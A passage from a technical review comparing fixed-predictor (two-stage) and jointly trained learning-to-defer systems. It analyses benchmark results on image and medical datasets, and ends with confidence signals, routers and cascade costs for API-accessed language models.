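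Fixing the predictor protects its class scores from this effect too, but choosing among many experts is still not easy. In the two-stage loss for several experts, the predictor and the experts still share one softmax. With a predictor that is 60% accurate and ten experts that are each 90% accurate, the ideal shares are about 6% for the predictor and 9% for each expert, so the deferral rule has to learn from small differences.

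## Benchmark experiments that compare a fixed predictor with joint training

In theory, joint training can find better systems than two-stage learning, but a deferral fee can damage the predictor that joint training produces. Benchmark experiments have found both effects. Joint training clearly outperforms two-stage learning when the predictor is very small, or when a simulated expert always labels some classes correctly and guesses on the rest. In experiments with recorded human answers, which mostly use pretrained networks, the best joint and two-stage methods score within one percentage point of each other.

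### Small and large predictors

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) reports an early comparison on two tasks. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort galaxies into five classes. The experiment used one volunteer's label as the expert's answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the true label. It had 10,000 training cases and 4,000 test cases. In CAMELYON16, pathologists look for breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. The expert's answer came from a panel working under time pressure, and the true label came from a pathologist with unlimited time. Only 127 slides had panel answers.

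The main method estimates how much the system would gain by asking the expert and compares that gain with the fee. The two-stage version trains each part separately, while the joint version trains all parts on the loss of the whole system. The table shows how much joint training reduced the total loss (errors plus fees) for fees from 0 to 0.2. A negative figure means joint training did worse for at least one of those fees.

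| Task | Predictor | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% |

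Joint training helps less as the predictor grows, as one would expect if a small model can get some cases right only by getting others wrong. Results from a simpler method, which always uses the expert's answer after requesting it, gave mixed support for this pattern. On the slides, joint training reduced this method's loss by up to 15% with 20 hidden units and made no difference with 50. But on the galaxies, it reduced the loss by 10–15% with one layer and 29% with two.

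Among the simpler systems with 50 hidden units, joint training tied with a fixed predictor when both kinds of error counted equally, but it had an advantage of up to 10% when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm.

More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region containing 10% of the slides. The fixed predictor was wrong on 29% of the slides in that region, and the jointly trained one on none. The joint predictor made more errors on slides that the pathologists almost always read correctly. Joint training should shift errors in this way, but the region contains only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement there amounts to roughly four slides. The total loss fell by 2%. On CAMELYON16, not all the differences for the main method were statistically significant.

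Even the joint systems for CAMELYON16 left the largest network unchanged. This pretrained image network turned each slide into a map of cancer probabilities, and the small predictors in the table took measurements of that map as inputs. The experiment therefore compares two ways of training a small final model. A hospital that can read its classifier's outputs could train such a model without access to the vendor's weights.

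Charusaie and colleagues tested predictors of eight sizes on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. The predictors were convolutional networks with between one and 100 channels per layer, and the researchers repeated the training ten times. They simulated an expert who is always right on the first five classes and guesses on the others. Joint training's lead in accuracy shrank as the predictor grew, although they show this only in a plot and don't report the numbers.

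They read this as agreement with their theorem on the worst-case gap, but the deferral network was always as large as the largest predictor. If the number of parameters stands in for VC dimension, the theorem's upper bound on the gap is therefore never below 1, and any result would have been compatible with it.

The simulated expert also suits joint training unusually well because its expertise is split cleanly by class, which is rarely true of real experts. Once the deferral rule can recognise the expert's five classes, the predictor can use all its capacity on the other five.

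### How much of the gap comes from the deferral rule

The two-stage system of Charusaie and colleagues was also at a disadvantage because its deferral rule was not trained on the system loss. Instead, a second network was trained to predict the expert's errors, and the system deferred when the expert's estimated accuracy was higher than the predictor's confidence. The confidence scores of neural networks are often too high, so this kind of rule keeps cases that it should defer.

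Results from Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the choice of deferral rule can matter more than whether the predictor is fixed. They used the same kind of simulated expert on CIFAR-10, with a three-layer network, and included two deferral rules for a predictor trained alone.

| Method | System accuracy |
|---|---|
| Joint training with the 2023 loss | 79.5% |
| Joint training with Mozannar and Sontag's loss | 78.5% |
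| Fixed predictor, confidence thresholding | 74.7% |
| Fixed predictor, comparison of confidences | 62.1% |

The 2023 loss leads one rule by 17.4 points and the other by 4.8. Both rules use a predictor trained without the expert, so most of the larger gap must come from the rule. It is surprising that the comparison rule did worse, because only that rule takes the expert's strengths into account. Its poor result suggests that the confidence estimates were bad. A rule trained on the system loss might have reduced the gap below 4.8 points, but neither group included one among its baselines.

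### Recorded human answers

Mozannar and colleagues tested the same methods in nine settings with recorded human answers. These cover predictions of reoffending (COMPAS), ordinary photographs (CIFAR-10H), hate speech, photographs with four levels of added noise (ImageNet-16H), and two findings on chest X-rays. The table compares the better of the two fixed-predictor rules with the best of five joint methods.

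| Setting | Best fixed-predictor rule | Best joint method |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67.8% | 68.2% |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| Hate speech | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 80 | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 95 | 87.5% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 110 | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-16H, noise 125 | 75.6% | 75.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Airspace opacity | 90.5% | 91.3% |

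Each approach does better in four of the nine settings, and they tie in the other. Most of the differences are too small to mean much. ImageNet-16H has about 1,200 images, a fifth of them used for testing, so a difference of 0.7 points, averaged over five random splits, is fewer than two images per test set.

Choosing the best of five joint methods after seeing the results also favours joint training. On its own, the 2023 loss beats the better fixed-predictor rule in only three of the nine settings. Mozannar and Sontag's loss beats the comparison of confidences in two settings and ties with it in one.

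Some features of the experimental design make the two approaches more alike. On ImageNet-16H, the researchers started from a pretrained network and trained only its last layer, so joint training could change little of the predictor. For every method, they kept the model from the epoch with the best system accuracy on validation cases, so the expert's answers could influence the choice of the "fixed" predictor. They also tuned the 2023 loss by mixing it with ordinary cross-entropy. With almost all the weight on cross-entropy, the system behaves much like a separately trained predictor with a confidence threshold.

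Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of confidences first on a new problem. The real-data results support starting with a fixed predictor, although plain thresholding beat the comparison in six of the nine settings. Mozannar and colleagues recommend their joint loss more broadly for maximising accuracy, especially when the model has to be small, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the simulated experts. On their synthetic data with a perfect linear solution, the 2023 loss reached 97.9% accuracy and the better fixed-predictor rule reached 91.8%.

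### When few cases have expert answers

In the comparisons so far, both approaches had an expert answer for every case in the deferral experiment. Charusaie and colleagues also tested what happens when most of these answers are missing. They kept the simulated CIFAR-10 expert and varied the share of training images with an expert answer. The two-stage predictor learned from all the images, while joint training used only those with expert answers.

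Two-stage learning was more accurate than joint training when images without expert answers outnumbered those with them. When expert answers were scarce, joint training was less accurate even if it started from a predictor trained on all the images. The two-stage system did better even though it deferred by comparing confidences, so a better deferral rule might have increased the difference. The paper gives these results as plots too, so the size of the difference is hard to state.

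This experiment is more relevant than the one on predictor size to a hospital with a large archive of labelled scans and a few hundred radiologist readings. But it covers only one dataset and one expert, whose errors follow a very regular pattern. A network can learn from relatively few answers that an expert knows cats but not trucks. Learning which scans a particular radiologist tends to misread could take far more answers, and both approaches would need them.

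### When deferral carries a fee

When Narasimhan and colleagues compared the approaches, they applied a penalty to each deferral. Their expert was a specialist network trained on only some of the classes.

| Dataset | Predictor | Expert | Classes the expert was trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | ResNet-56 | The first 5 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-8 | ResNet-56 | 50 of 100 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-v2 | EfficientNet-B0 | Dogs |

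The experiments compared two post-hoc methods with two joint losses, Mozannar and Sontag's and the one-versus-all loss, by varying the fee for deferring and plotting deferral curves. The post-hoc methods were more accurate at most points, especially where the system deferred few cases. At those points the fee was high, the joint losses fit the predictor badly, and the joint systems were much less accurate than an ordinary predictor that never deferred. The results appear as curves, without a table of accuracies.

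The 2022 curves were strong evidence against the joint losses available at the time. In 2024, Liu, Cao and colleagues proposed joint losses without the smoothing that causes the poor fit, so the curves are no longer evidence that joint training in general handles fees badly.

The experiment is also weaker evidence for a bought predictor than it first appears, because both post-hoc methods, the retrained deferral score and the two-estimate rule, started from a network that had already learned from the expert's answers rather than from an ordinary model. The results therefore support leaving the fee out of the predictor's training, but they do not show that the predictor can do without the expert's answers.

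In the *Supplementary material for "Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert"*, Narasimhan and colleagues come closer to testing an off-the-shelf predictor. They trained a predictor with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, froze it, and trained a deferral score with the weighted loss. For most values of the deferral fee, this system did worse than the systems whose first stage had included the expert. They conclude that it helps to train the predictor with a loss that allows deferral.

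There are other possible explanations. The deferral model was only a linear layer on the predictor's internal features, and a linear layer may be too simple to find the expert's strengths from features that weren't trained for this. In the systems that did better, the features had already been trained to help predict the expert's errors, and the rule could also start from a deferral score learned in the first stage. A hospital could instead train a separate deferral network on the scans, so that it wouldn't depend on the predictor's features.

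The same supplement reports that, at almost every point, at least one of the proposed methods beat the comparison of confidences with an ordinary predictor. However, this result takes the best of four proposed combinations at each point, an advantage that no single method would have in use.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer joint losses have changed the baseline for fixed predictors. Montreuil and colleagues tested six of these losses on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-12 predictor and 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose abilities largely overlapped. The main results include the predictor trained alone, which never defers, but no two-stage method.

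| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled loss | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Predictor alone, no deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| 2025 loss of Mao, Mohri and Zhong | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Montreuil and colleagues' decoupled loss was the only one that improved on the predictor alone at every number of experts. The predictor trained with the 2025 loss had about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes, probably because straight-line losses give a weak training signal.

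The decoupled loss trains the class scores with ordinary cross-entropy and gives each expert a separate score for the chance that the expert is right. In symbols, for $J$ experts,

$$-\log p_y-\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(t_j\log u_j+(1-t_j)\log(1-u_j)\Big)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability on the true label, $u_j$ is the estimated chance that expert $j$ is right, $t_j$ is 1 if that expert was right and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on the experts' part. The system uses the expert with the highest $u_j$ if that value exceeds the highest class probability.

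The experts' answers do not appear in the part of the loss that trains the class scores, so they can affect the predictor only through network layers that the class scores share with the expert scores. On CIFAR-10, the predictor was 90.8% to 90.9% accurate inside the joint system and 90.8% to 91.1% accurate when trained alone, so this influence made almost no difference to its accuracy. The best joint method in this comparison therefore did not gain by adapting the predictor to the experts. A two-stage system that trained the same expert scores on a fixed ResNet-12 might do about as well, though the main results do not include such a system.

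With one expert and $\lambda=1$, the decoupled loss is the same as the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used in 2022 to estimate class probabilities and the expert's error rate together. A post-hoc method and a leading joint method therefore use the same loss. Both learn how accurate the predictor and the expert are, then compare the two.

Two other results qualify this picture. On a forest-cover dataset with five pretrained models as experts, the decoupled system's predictor reached 94.1%, compared with 92.9% for the predictor trained alone. Learning to predict the experts' mistakes may have improved the shared layers, which could not happen with a fixed predictor. But the whole system scored 93.4%, so if both figures cover all the test cases, it would have done better by never deferring. In an experiment on photographs with real annotators, Montreuil and colleagues froze a pretrained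 network and trained only the layers on top. Asymmetric softmax still fell from 89.0% with five annotators to 47.0% with twenty, so freezing most of a network does not protect its predictions if a joint loss still trains the class scores.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared a joint method and a two-stage method on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% showing glaucoma. Both deferred well at first but got worse at deferral rates of around 15% and 40%. Several simpler systems, which trained a classifier alone and deferred its most uncertain cases, behaved better. On images with added noise, the two-stage method tended to defer images it would have classified correctly.

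The study provides less evidence about deferral to an actual expert. Neither training loss contains an expert's answers, so both methods learned as if the expert were always right. The second stage of the two-stage method also predicted the diagnosis again, so the system did not keep a fixed predictor's answer.

The measure of success can also mislead. Wundram and Baumgartner scored balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, on the images that the system did not defer. They criticise the two-stage method for deferring mostly diseased eyes, but its accuracy was only 44.2% on those, compared with 98.1% on healthy ones. In a made-up example, suppose the predictor is right on 44 of 100 diseased eyes, and the rule defers 60 of them, including 40 that the predictor gets right. The predictor is then right on only 4 of the remaining 40, so balanced accuracy falls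 sharply. But if the expert reads every deferred image correctly, there are 20 fewer missed cases than without deferral.

Other recent results are harder to use for this question. Mao reports better results for a two-stage method than for a joint one and attributes them to easier optimisation, but the systems in that test abstain at a fixed penalty instead of deferring to an expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* tests both joint and two-stage losses with ResNet-16 models, but it uses different baselines and a different set of experts for each, so the accuracies do not show which approach is better.

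### What each approach costs

The difference in cost is clearest when something changes after training.

| Situation | Two-stage learning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Building the first system | Train or buy a predictor, then train the rule | Train both together, often with several settings |
| A new fee | Move a cutoff or retrain the rule | Retrain the system, or move a cutoff and keep the old predictor |
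| A new expert | Collect new answers and retrain the rule | Collect new answers and retrain the system |
| Each new case | Run the predictor and a deferral model | Often run one network with an extra output |

Narasimhan and colleagues list 256 training passes through the data for the CIFAR datasets and 90 for ImageNet, with no separate figure for the second stage. Their joint losses needed a new model for every fee, so ten fees on CIFAR-100 would take 2,560 passes, while the method that adjusts a comparison of two estimates would take 256. Mao notes that training a large model can take days or months, which would make even one extra run time-consuming, but gives no measured comparison.

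In the glaucoma study, Wundram and Baumgartner had to train ten models for each learned method to cover a range of deferral rates. Small changes in the cost setting caused large jumps in the rate, and they had trouble finding settings that gave high rates. Their two-stage method had the same problem because its second-stage loss included the cost. For the uncertainty-based methods, they trained each system once and tried 200 thresholds.

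Joint training doesn't always require a new run for each deferral rate. Mozannar and colleagues plotted curves for their joint systems by moving the cutoff on the deferral score. This takes little compute, but the predictor stays adapted to the cases that the original rule left to it. If a hospital loses half its radiologists, a predictor that gave up accuracy on the cases they read best will have to answer more of those cases itself.

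Joint losses can also need extra training runs for tuning. Charusaie and colleagues tried four values of the weight $\alpha$ in their joint loss. Their two-stage system had no such weight to tune and needed two networks, one to predict the classes and one to predict the expert's errors.

Expert answers may cost more than computation, in which case two-stage learning saves less. Both approaches need new answers when the expert changes, even if only the rule is retrained. Two-stage learning has an advantage when there are many labelled cases without expert answers, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment with missing answers. None of the main comparisons includes the number of answers a system needs to adapt to a replacement expert.

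The extra computation for each new case depends on the design. A linear deferral score on the predictor's internal features adds almost none but requires access to those features. With black-box access, the deferral model has to be a second network that processes the input. The two-stage method in the glaucoma study needed much more computation because it ran an ensemble of ten networks on every image before deciding.

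Narasimhan and colleagues also plot accuracy against computation per case on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using a larger network as the expert for all classes. The post-hoc methods clearly beat the two joint losses, particularly when the computing budget was small. They did about as well as confidence thresholding or slightly better, so in this setting thresholding an ordinary predictor's confidence gave most of the benefit without any training for deferral.

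## Benchmark experiments that compare deferral rules for the same fixed predictor

For a fixed predictor, the choice of deferral rule matters little on ordinary image data, where a threshold on the predictor's confidence does about as well as most trained rules. The rules differ more when the expert is a specialist, when training labels are noisy, or when some classes are rare in the training data. Trained rules usually beat thresholding in those settings, but no single rule was best in all of them.

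### A small network that reads only probabilities

Most of the evidence comes from two studies with nearly the same design. Jitkrittum and colleagues compared thresholding with regression rules such as Diff-01 and MaxProb, and Soen and colleagues adapted their set-up to test the density-ratio losses. In both studies, the predictor and the expert were image networks, and the expert was usually larger. The researchers froze both networks and trained a deferral model on held-out images.

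The deferral model receives the predictor's ten highest probabilities, its top-ranked class and the entropy of all its probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are), but not the image. These inputs pass through hidden layers of 64 and 16 units to produce a score. Every trained rule uses the same inputs and network architecture, so differences in accuracy come from the training loss.

Training the deferral model takes little compute. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained each one in a few minutes, compared with about seven hours on eight specialised chips for their ImageNet predictor.

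Soen and colleagues used CIFAR-100 and two medical datasets, PathMNIST (colon tissue, nine classes) and DermaMNIST (skin lesions, seven classes). They compared thresholding, Diff-01, MaxProb, the multi-expert loss with a single expert, and two versions of the density-ratio loss. The *cross-entropy version* scores each model with a generalised form of cross-entropy, and the *distance version* uses the distance between the model's probabilities and the true label. They trained each deferral model 11 times with the same predictor and expert. The spread they report therefore reflects only variation in training the deferral model, and the rules might rank differently with another predictor of the same kind.

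### Ordinary data

In one test on clean CIFAR-100 images, the predictor was about 60.6% accurate and the expert about 67.9%. With half the images deferred, thresholding reached 68.17%, MaxProb 68.24%, Diff-01 67.91% and both density-ratio versions about 68.2%. Only the multi-expert loss was clearly lower, at 66.74%. Most of the rules matched or slightly beat the expert while consulting it on half the images, and thresholding did so without training.

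Jitkrittum and colleagues found the same on ImageNet when they trained the expert on every class. They also paired a highly accurate expert on handwritten digits with a predictor that had only two hidden units. Thresholding was again competitive, as theory predicts when the expert's accuracy hardly varies.

### Specialist experts

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested deferral to a specialist by training an ImageNet expert on all the dog images and only a small share of the others. The predictor had learned all 1,000 classes, 119 of which are dogs. Their curves show trained rules outperforming thresholding, especially at low deferral rates. Soen and colleagues repeated the experiment and published the numerical results. This table gives the system's accuracy with 25% of images deferred, for experts trained on different shares of the non-dog images.

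| Rule | All non-dog images | 4% of them | 2% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone, no deferral | 67.57% | 67.57% | 67.57% |
| Random deferral | 68.38% | 61.45% | 59.20% |
| Multi-expert loss | 69.37% | 62.08% | 61.18% |
| Confidence thresholding | 70.01% | 63.69% | 62.94% |
| MaxProb | 70.36% | 65.25% | 64.79% |
| Diff-01 | 70.17% | 66.12% | 65.42% |
| Density ratio, distance version | 70.17% | 66.46% | 65.93% |

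With either specialist, every rule in the table makes the system less accurate than the predictor alone, because the deferral rate is too high for these experts. Dogs make up about 12% of the images, so more than half of the deferred images must show something else.

The possible improvement is small. On non-dog images, the predictor was 67.14% accurate and the expert trained on 4% of them was 38.27% accurate. Combined with the overall accuracies, these figures imply that the predictor is right on about 71% of dog images and the expert on about 79%. Deferring every dog and nothing else would raise the system's accuracy from 67.6% to about 68.5%. The lowest deferral rate in these ImageNet results is 25%, so they mainly show how well each rule limits the loss of accuracy when a system defers too much.

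The order of the rules is still informative. With the 4% specialist, the density-ratio loss leads thresholding by 2.8 percentage points. When Soen and colleagues scored only the non-dog images, the lead shrank to 1.0 point, so most of the advantage came from separating dogs from everything else, which is easy to do from the predicted label. The density-ratio loss leads Diff-01 by only 0.34 points, less than the standard deviation of Diff-01's accuracy across the 11 runs.

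MaxProb does worse than Diff-01 with both specialists. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that this is likely because MaxProb relies on the expert's confidence, and an expert trained only on dogs can be highly confident about pictures of other things.

The results for the multi-expert loss are harder to explain. With the 4% specialist and half the images deferred, this loss scored 54.44%, slightly below the 55.32% from random deferral. Its ideal score would be higher for dogs than for other images, at about 0.53 compared with 0.36, so the problem must lie in how the score was learned. The nearly equivalent density-ratio loss, with right-or-wrong losses and equal temperatures, reached 65.75% at a deferral rate of 25%, compared with 62.08% for the multi-expert loss. The two runs used different smooth functions, apparently an exponential loss for the multi-expert method and a least-squares loss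 for the density ratio. The choice of smooth function may matter more than the choice between the two methods.

The density-ratio loss with a consistency guarantee did not do best. Soen and colleagues had proved exact consistency for right-or-wrong losses with unequal temperatures. With temperatures of 0.5 and 0.4, which correspond to a fee of about 0.07, this version scored 64.93% with the 4% specialist at a deferral rate of 25%. The distance version, which has no such guarantee, scored 66.46%. This comparison does not directly test the theorem, because at a fee of 0.07 the best rule would probably defer far fewer than 25% of the images.

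The experts in the medical experiments were less specialised. The PathMNIST expert learned from all the images in three classes associated with tumours and from 20% of the others. The DermaMNIST expert was trained in the same way to specialise in melanoma and moles. Both experts were less accurate overall than the predictor, with accuracies of about 83.2% and 72.4% respectively. The table again shows accuracy with 25% of images deferred.

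| Rule | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone, no deferral | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| Random deferral | 84.55% | 75.06% |
| Diff-01 | 84.94% | 76.43% |
| MaxProb | 87.09% | 76.41% |
| Density ratio, cross-entropy version | 87.05% | 76.46% |
| Density ratio, distance version | 86.23% | 76.45% |

On PathMNIST, a weaker expert does raise the system's accuracy, by about two points. But Diff-01, one of the strongest rules on ImageNet, produced no gain on PathMNIST. Soen and colleagues suggest that it overfitted. This explanation is less convincing than it would be for ImageNet, because with nine classes the deferral model has only about 2,400 adjustable weights, and it was trained on 10,004 images.

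Another possibility is a shift in the data. PathMNIST takes its test images from a different clinical centre than its training and validation images. The predictor and the expert may both have been right on almost every validation image, which would have left Diff-01 with targets that were nearly all zero. The distance version also varied widely between runs on PathMNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.63 points, while the cross-entropy version was stable. Some of the distance version's runs may therefore have failed in a similar way.

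On DermaMNIST, the gain in accuracy over the predictor alone is about half a percentage point, or ten of the 2,005 test images. The four trained rules in the table differ by about one image. Differences are larger elsewhere. Accuracy with the multi-expert loss fell to 74.14%, below random deferral, and Soen and colleagues report that thresholding also did extremely badly.

The paper describes the density-ratio method as best or second best in all the corrupted settings. That ranking uses whichever of the method's two versions did better in each setting. The cross-entropy version did better with the PathMNIST specialist and the distance version did better elsewhere, but a developer would have to choose between them before seeing the test results.

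### Noisy labels and rare classes

To simulate label noise, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Neither the predictor nor the expert could then learn those classes, so thresholding sent images from them to the expert for no benefit. The trained rules learned to leave the least confident cases with the predictor, and they beat thresholding over a wide range of deferral rates. They also beat it in a chain of three networks with a separate rule for each step. Diff-01 also clearly beat thresholding on a version of Mini-ImageNet in which 60% of the labels were noisy, so the result does not depend on artificially scrambled classes.

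The benefit may be limited to low deferral rates. In the label-noise test by Soen and colleagues, Diff-01 reached 60.24% with a quarter of the images deferred, compared with 58.98% for the multi-expert loss and 57.86% for random deferral. With half the images deferred, Diff-01 reached 61.23% and thresholding 61.32%. Only a tenth of the classes had random labels in that study's main setting, so a rule that defers enough images can waste some deferrals and still make most of the useful ones.

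These results depend on the expert being another network that learned from the same bad labels. A radiologist did not learn from the vendor's dataset, so if the vendor had mislabelled one disease throughout, the classifier would be unsure about it but the radiologist would still recognise it. Thresholding would then send the radiologist the right scans, and a rule that had learned not to defer those scans would do harm. The hospital could find out which situation it faced only by training or testing the rule on its own radiologists' answers.

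To test distribution shift, both studies trained the networks on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-100. In the most skewed version, 25 classes had 500 training images each and the other 75 had 50 each, while all 100 were equally common in the test set. Jitkrittum and colleagues used a predictor with 8 layers and an expert with 56. The expert did better on the rare classes, and Diff-01 learned to send those images to it. In the experiment by Soen and colleagues, Diff-01 beat all the other rules, including the density-ratio losses. At a deferral rate of 10%, it reached 41.80%, compared with 40.70% for thresholding and 40.15% for random deferral.

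Part of this advantage comes from the data used to train the rule. Soen and colleagues trained the deferral model on 5,000 clean images, 50 from each class. For a rare class, the predictor itself had been trained on the same number of images. The trained rules could learn from this balanced sample which of the predictor's labels were unreliable, whereas thresholding used the predictor's original probabilities. Neither study tested a fairer baseline, which would use the same 5,000 images to correct those probabilities before applying a threshold.

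The held-out images also came from the same mix of classes as the test images. The experiments therefore cover a shift between the predictor's training and its later use, but not a second shift after the developer trains the deferral rule. Soen and colleagues warn that this second kind of shift could cause a large drop in performance. A hospital would face one whenever it bought a new scanner or began treating a different group of patients.

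### How a small deferral model can overfit

Jitkrittum and colleagues saw the clearest overfitting with a less extreme dog specialist, trained on 8% of the non-dog images. Diff-01 did well on the images used to train the rule but poorly on new ones. This expert had some ability on every class, so its advantage over the predictor was harder to predict than when the rule only had to separate dogs from other images.

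The deferral model's number of inputs grows with the number of classes, which gives it more capacity to memorise training examples. On ImageNet it has 1,011 inputs and about 65,800 adjustable weights, of which about 64,000 connect the predicted class to the first hidden layer. The training set had 10,000 images, or about ten per class, so the model could adjust its score for each predicted class from only a handful of examples. Diff-01's coarse targets make this overfitting worse. Removing the predicted class from the inputs would make the model much smaller, but it would also remove the best indicator of where a specialist is strong.

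Jitkrittum and colleagues already penalised large weights and stopped training after 20 passes through the data. They found that limiting the model's capacity helped, and left better remedies to later work.

Overfitting is likely to be a greater problem with human experts, whose answers cost more to collect. The expert in these studies was a network, so its answers cost almost nothing, and most of the deferral models had 5,000 to 10,000 of them to learn from. On DermaMNIST, they had 1,003. With a quarter of the images deferred, the standard deviation of Diff-01's accuracy across runs was 0.38 points on DermaMNIST, compared with 0.08 on clean CIFAR-100, though DermaMNIST's smaller test set accounts for some of the difference. A hospital with 300 radiologist readings would have less than a third as many expert answers as DermaMNIST.

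### Adding more experts

Mao and colleagues tested their multi-expert loss on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The predictor and the deferral model were 4-layer networks, and the experts had 10, 16 and 28 layers. Unlike the small models above, this deferral model took the image itself as input. The table gives average accuracies over three runs.

| Dataset | Fees | Predictor alone | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
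|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | 91.12% | 91.85% | 92.77% | 93.30% |
| SVHN | 0.10 to 0.14 | 91.12% | 91.66% | 92.05% | 92.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 70.56% | 72.63% | 75.84% | 77.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 to 0.34 | 70.56% | 71.73% | 72.31% | 72.42% |

Accuracy rises with every added expert, and Mao and colleagues take this as evidence for using several. But the experts differ in size, and if they were added in order of size, each step also introduced a stronger network. The results do not include the accuracy of each expert alone. If the 28-layer network is more than 77.68% accurate on CIFAR-10, then with no fee for deferring, sending it every image would be more accurate than using the deferral rule. The experiment also lacks even a confidence threshold for comparison, so it cannot show whether training with the loss led to good choices among the experts.

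Mao and colleagues do not report deferral rates, but the fees limit how often their rule could have deferred and still lowered the system loss. On CIFAR-10, with one expert and a fee of at least 0.30, accuracy rose by 1.17 percentage points. The system loss is lower than it would be without deferral only if the fees add up to less than that gain, which means deferring fewer than 3.9% of the images. With three experts, the limit is 6.2%. On SVHN, where the fees were lower, the limits are 5.4% with one expert and 10.7% with three.

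## Experiments with language models reached only through an API

An image classifier returns a probability for each class, and the largest one serves as its confidence. A language model returns text, and it spreads its probability over the many sentences that can express the same correct answer, so no single number gives its confidence in the answer.

Grading is harder too, because an open-ended answer rarely matches a reference word for word. Researchers either use a task metric, such as whether a program passes its tests, or have another language model grade the answer. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent $2,772 on API calls for the most capable models in their benchmark, including about $500 for judging. A judge's mistakes enter the deferral rule's training data, so the rule partly learns which model the judge tends to score higher.

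Each API call costs money, and some confidence signals require extra calls. Those calls add to the cost of every case, including the ones the system never defers.

### Signals of confidence in a text answer

Some APIs return the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote. A deferral rule has to reduce these probabilities to one confidence score, and the method can change which of two answers scores higher. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens, 99 with probability 0.99 and one, perhaps a date, with probability 0.2. Another has ten tokens, all with probability 0.9. The (geometric) average token probability is about 0.97 for the long answer and 0.9 for the short one, so the long answer scores higher. The short answer scores higher if the rule uses the lowest probability instead. It also scores higher if the rule multiplies all the probabilities, but mainly because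 it has fewer tokens.

In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) trained a deferral rule on quantiles of the token log-probabilities instead of choosing one summary of them. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared five fixed summaries and found that none was best overall. The lowest token probability worked better than an average on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

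If the API returns only text, agreement between repeated answers can serve as the score. Agreement is easy to measure when the answers are short, but checking whether two long answers mean the same thing may require another model.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number is cheaper. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested stated confidence on models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. They compared it with the probability of the judge's verdict and with their own method, *simulated annotators*, which prompts the judge several times with different examples of human preferences and averages the resulting probabilities. The table gives each method's AUROC on the AlpacaEval dataset. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

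| Judge | Verdict probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.642 | 0.550 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.581 | 0.505 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.632 |

Stated confidence was close to useless here. These judges are several generations old, and human preference is hard to predict because people disagree. Newer models may do better on questions with a definite answer.

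A deferral rule can still work when the model is overconfident, because a threshold depends only on how the scores rank the cases, but it fails when the scores vary too little. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested stated confidence on 2,100 scoring decisions in educational assessment, with three pairs of small and large models. The stated confidence of one small model, Gemini Lite, varied so little that no threshold brought the system close to the large model's accuracy.

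The remaining option is a separate small model that takes the question and the answer as input. An embedding model turns both texts into lists of numbers, and a simple regression learns from past cases to predict whether the answer is right. This method needs only text from the API, but the past cases must be labelled. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, scored answers in roughly this way.

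### Deciding before or after the first call

A *router* picks a model based on the question, before any model has answered. A *cascade* calls the predictor first and uses its answer to decide whether to call the expert. The cascade has more information, but the user pays for the predictor's answer even when the cascade discards it.

OpenAI's list prices per million tokens are $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with GPT-6 Luna, $2 and $10 with GPT-6 Sol, and $10 and $50 with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a company answers 1,000 questions, each with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.

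| Policy | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Luna answers everything | 0.35 |
| Sol answers everything | 7.00 |
| Astra answers everything | 35.00 |
| Router: Luna 80%, Astra 20% | 7.28 |
| Cascade: Luna first, 20% deferred to Astra | 7.35 |
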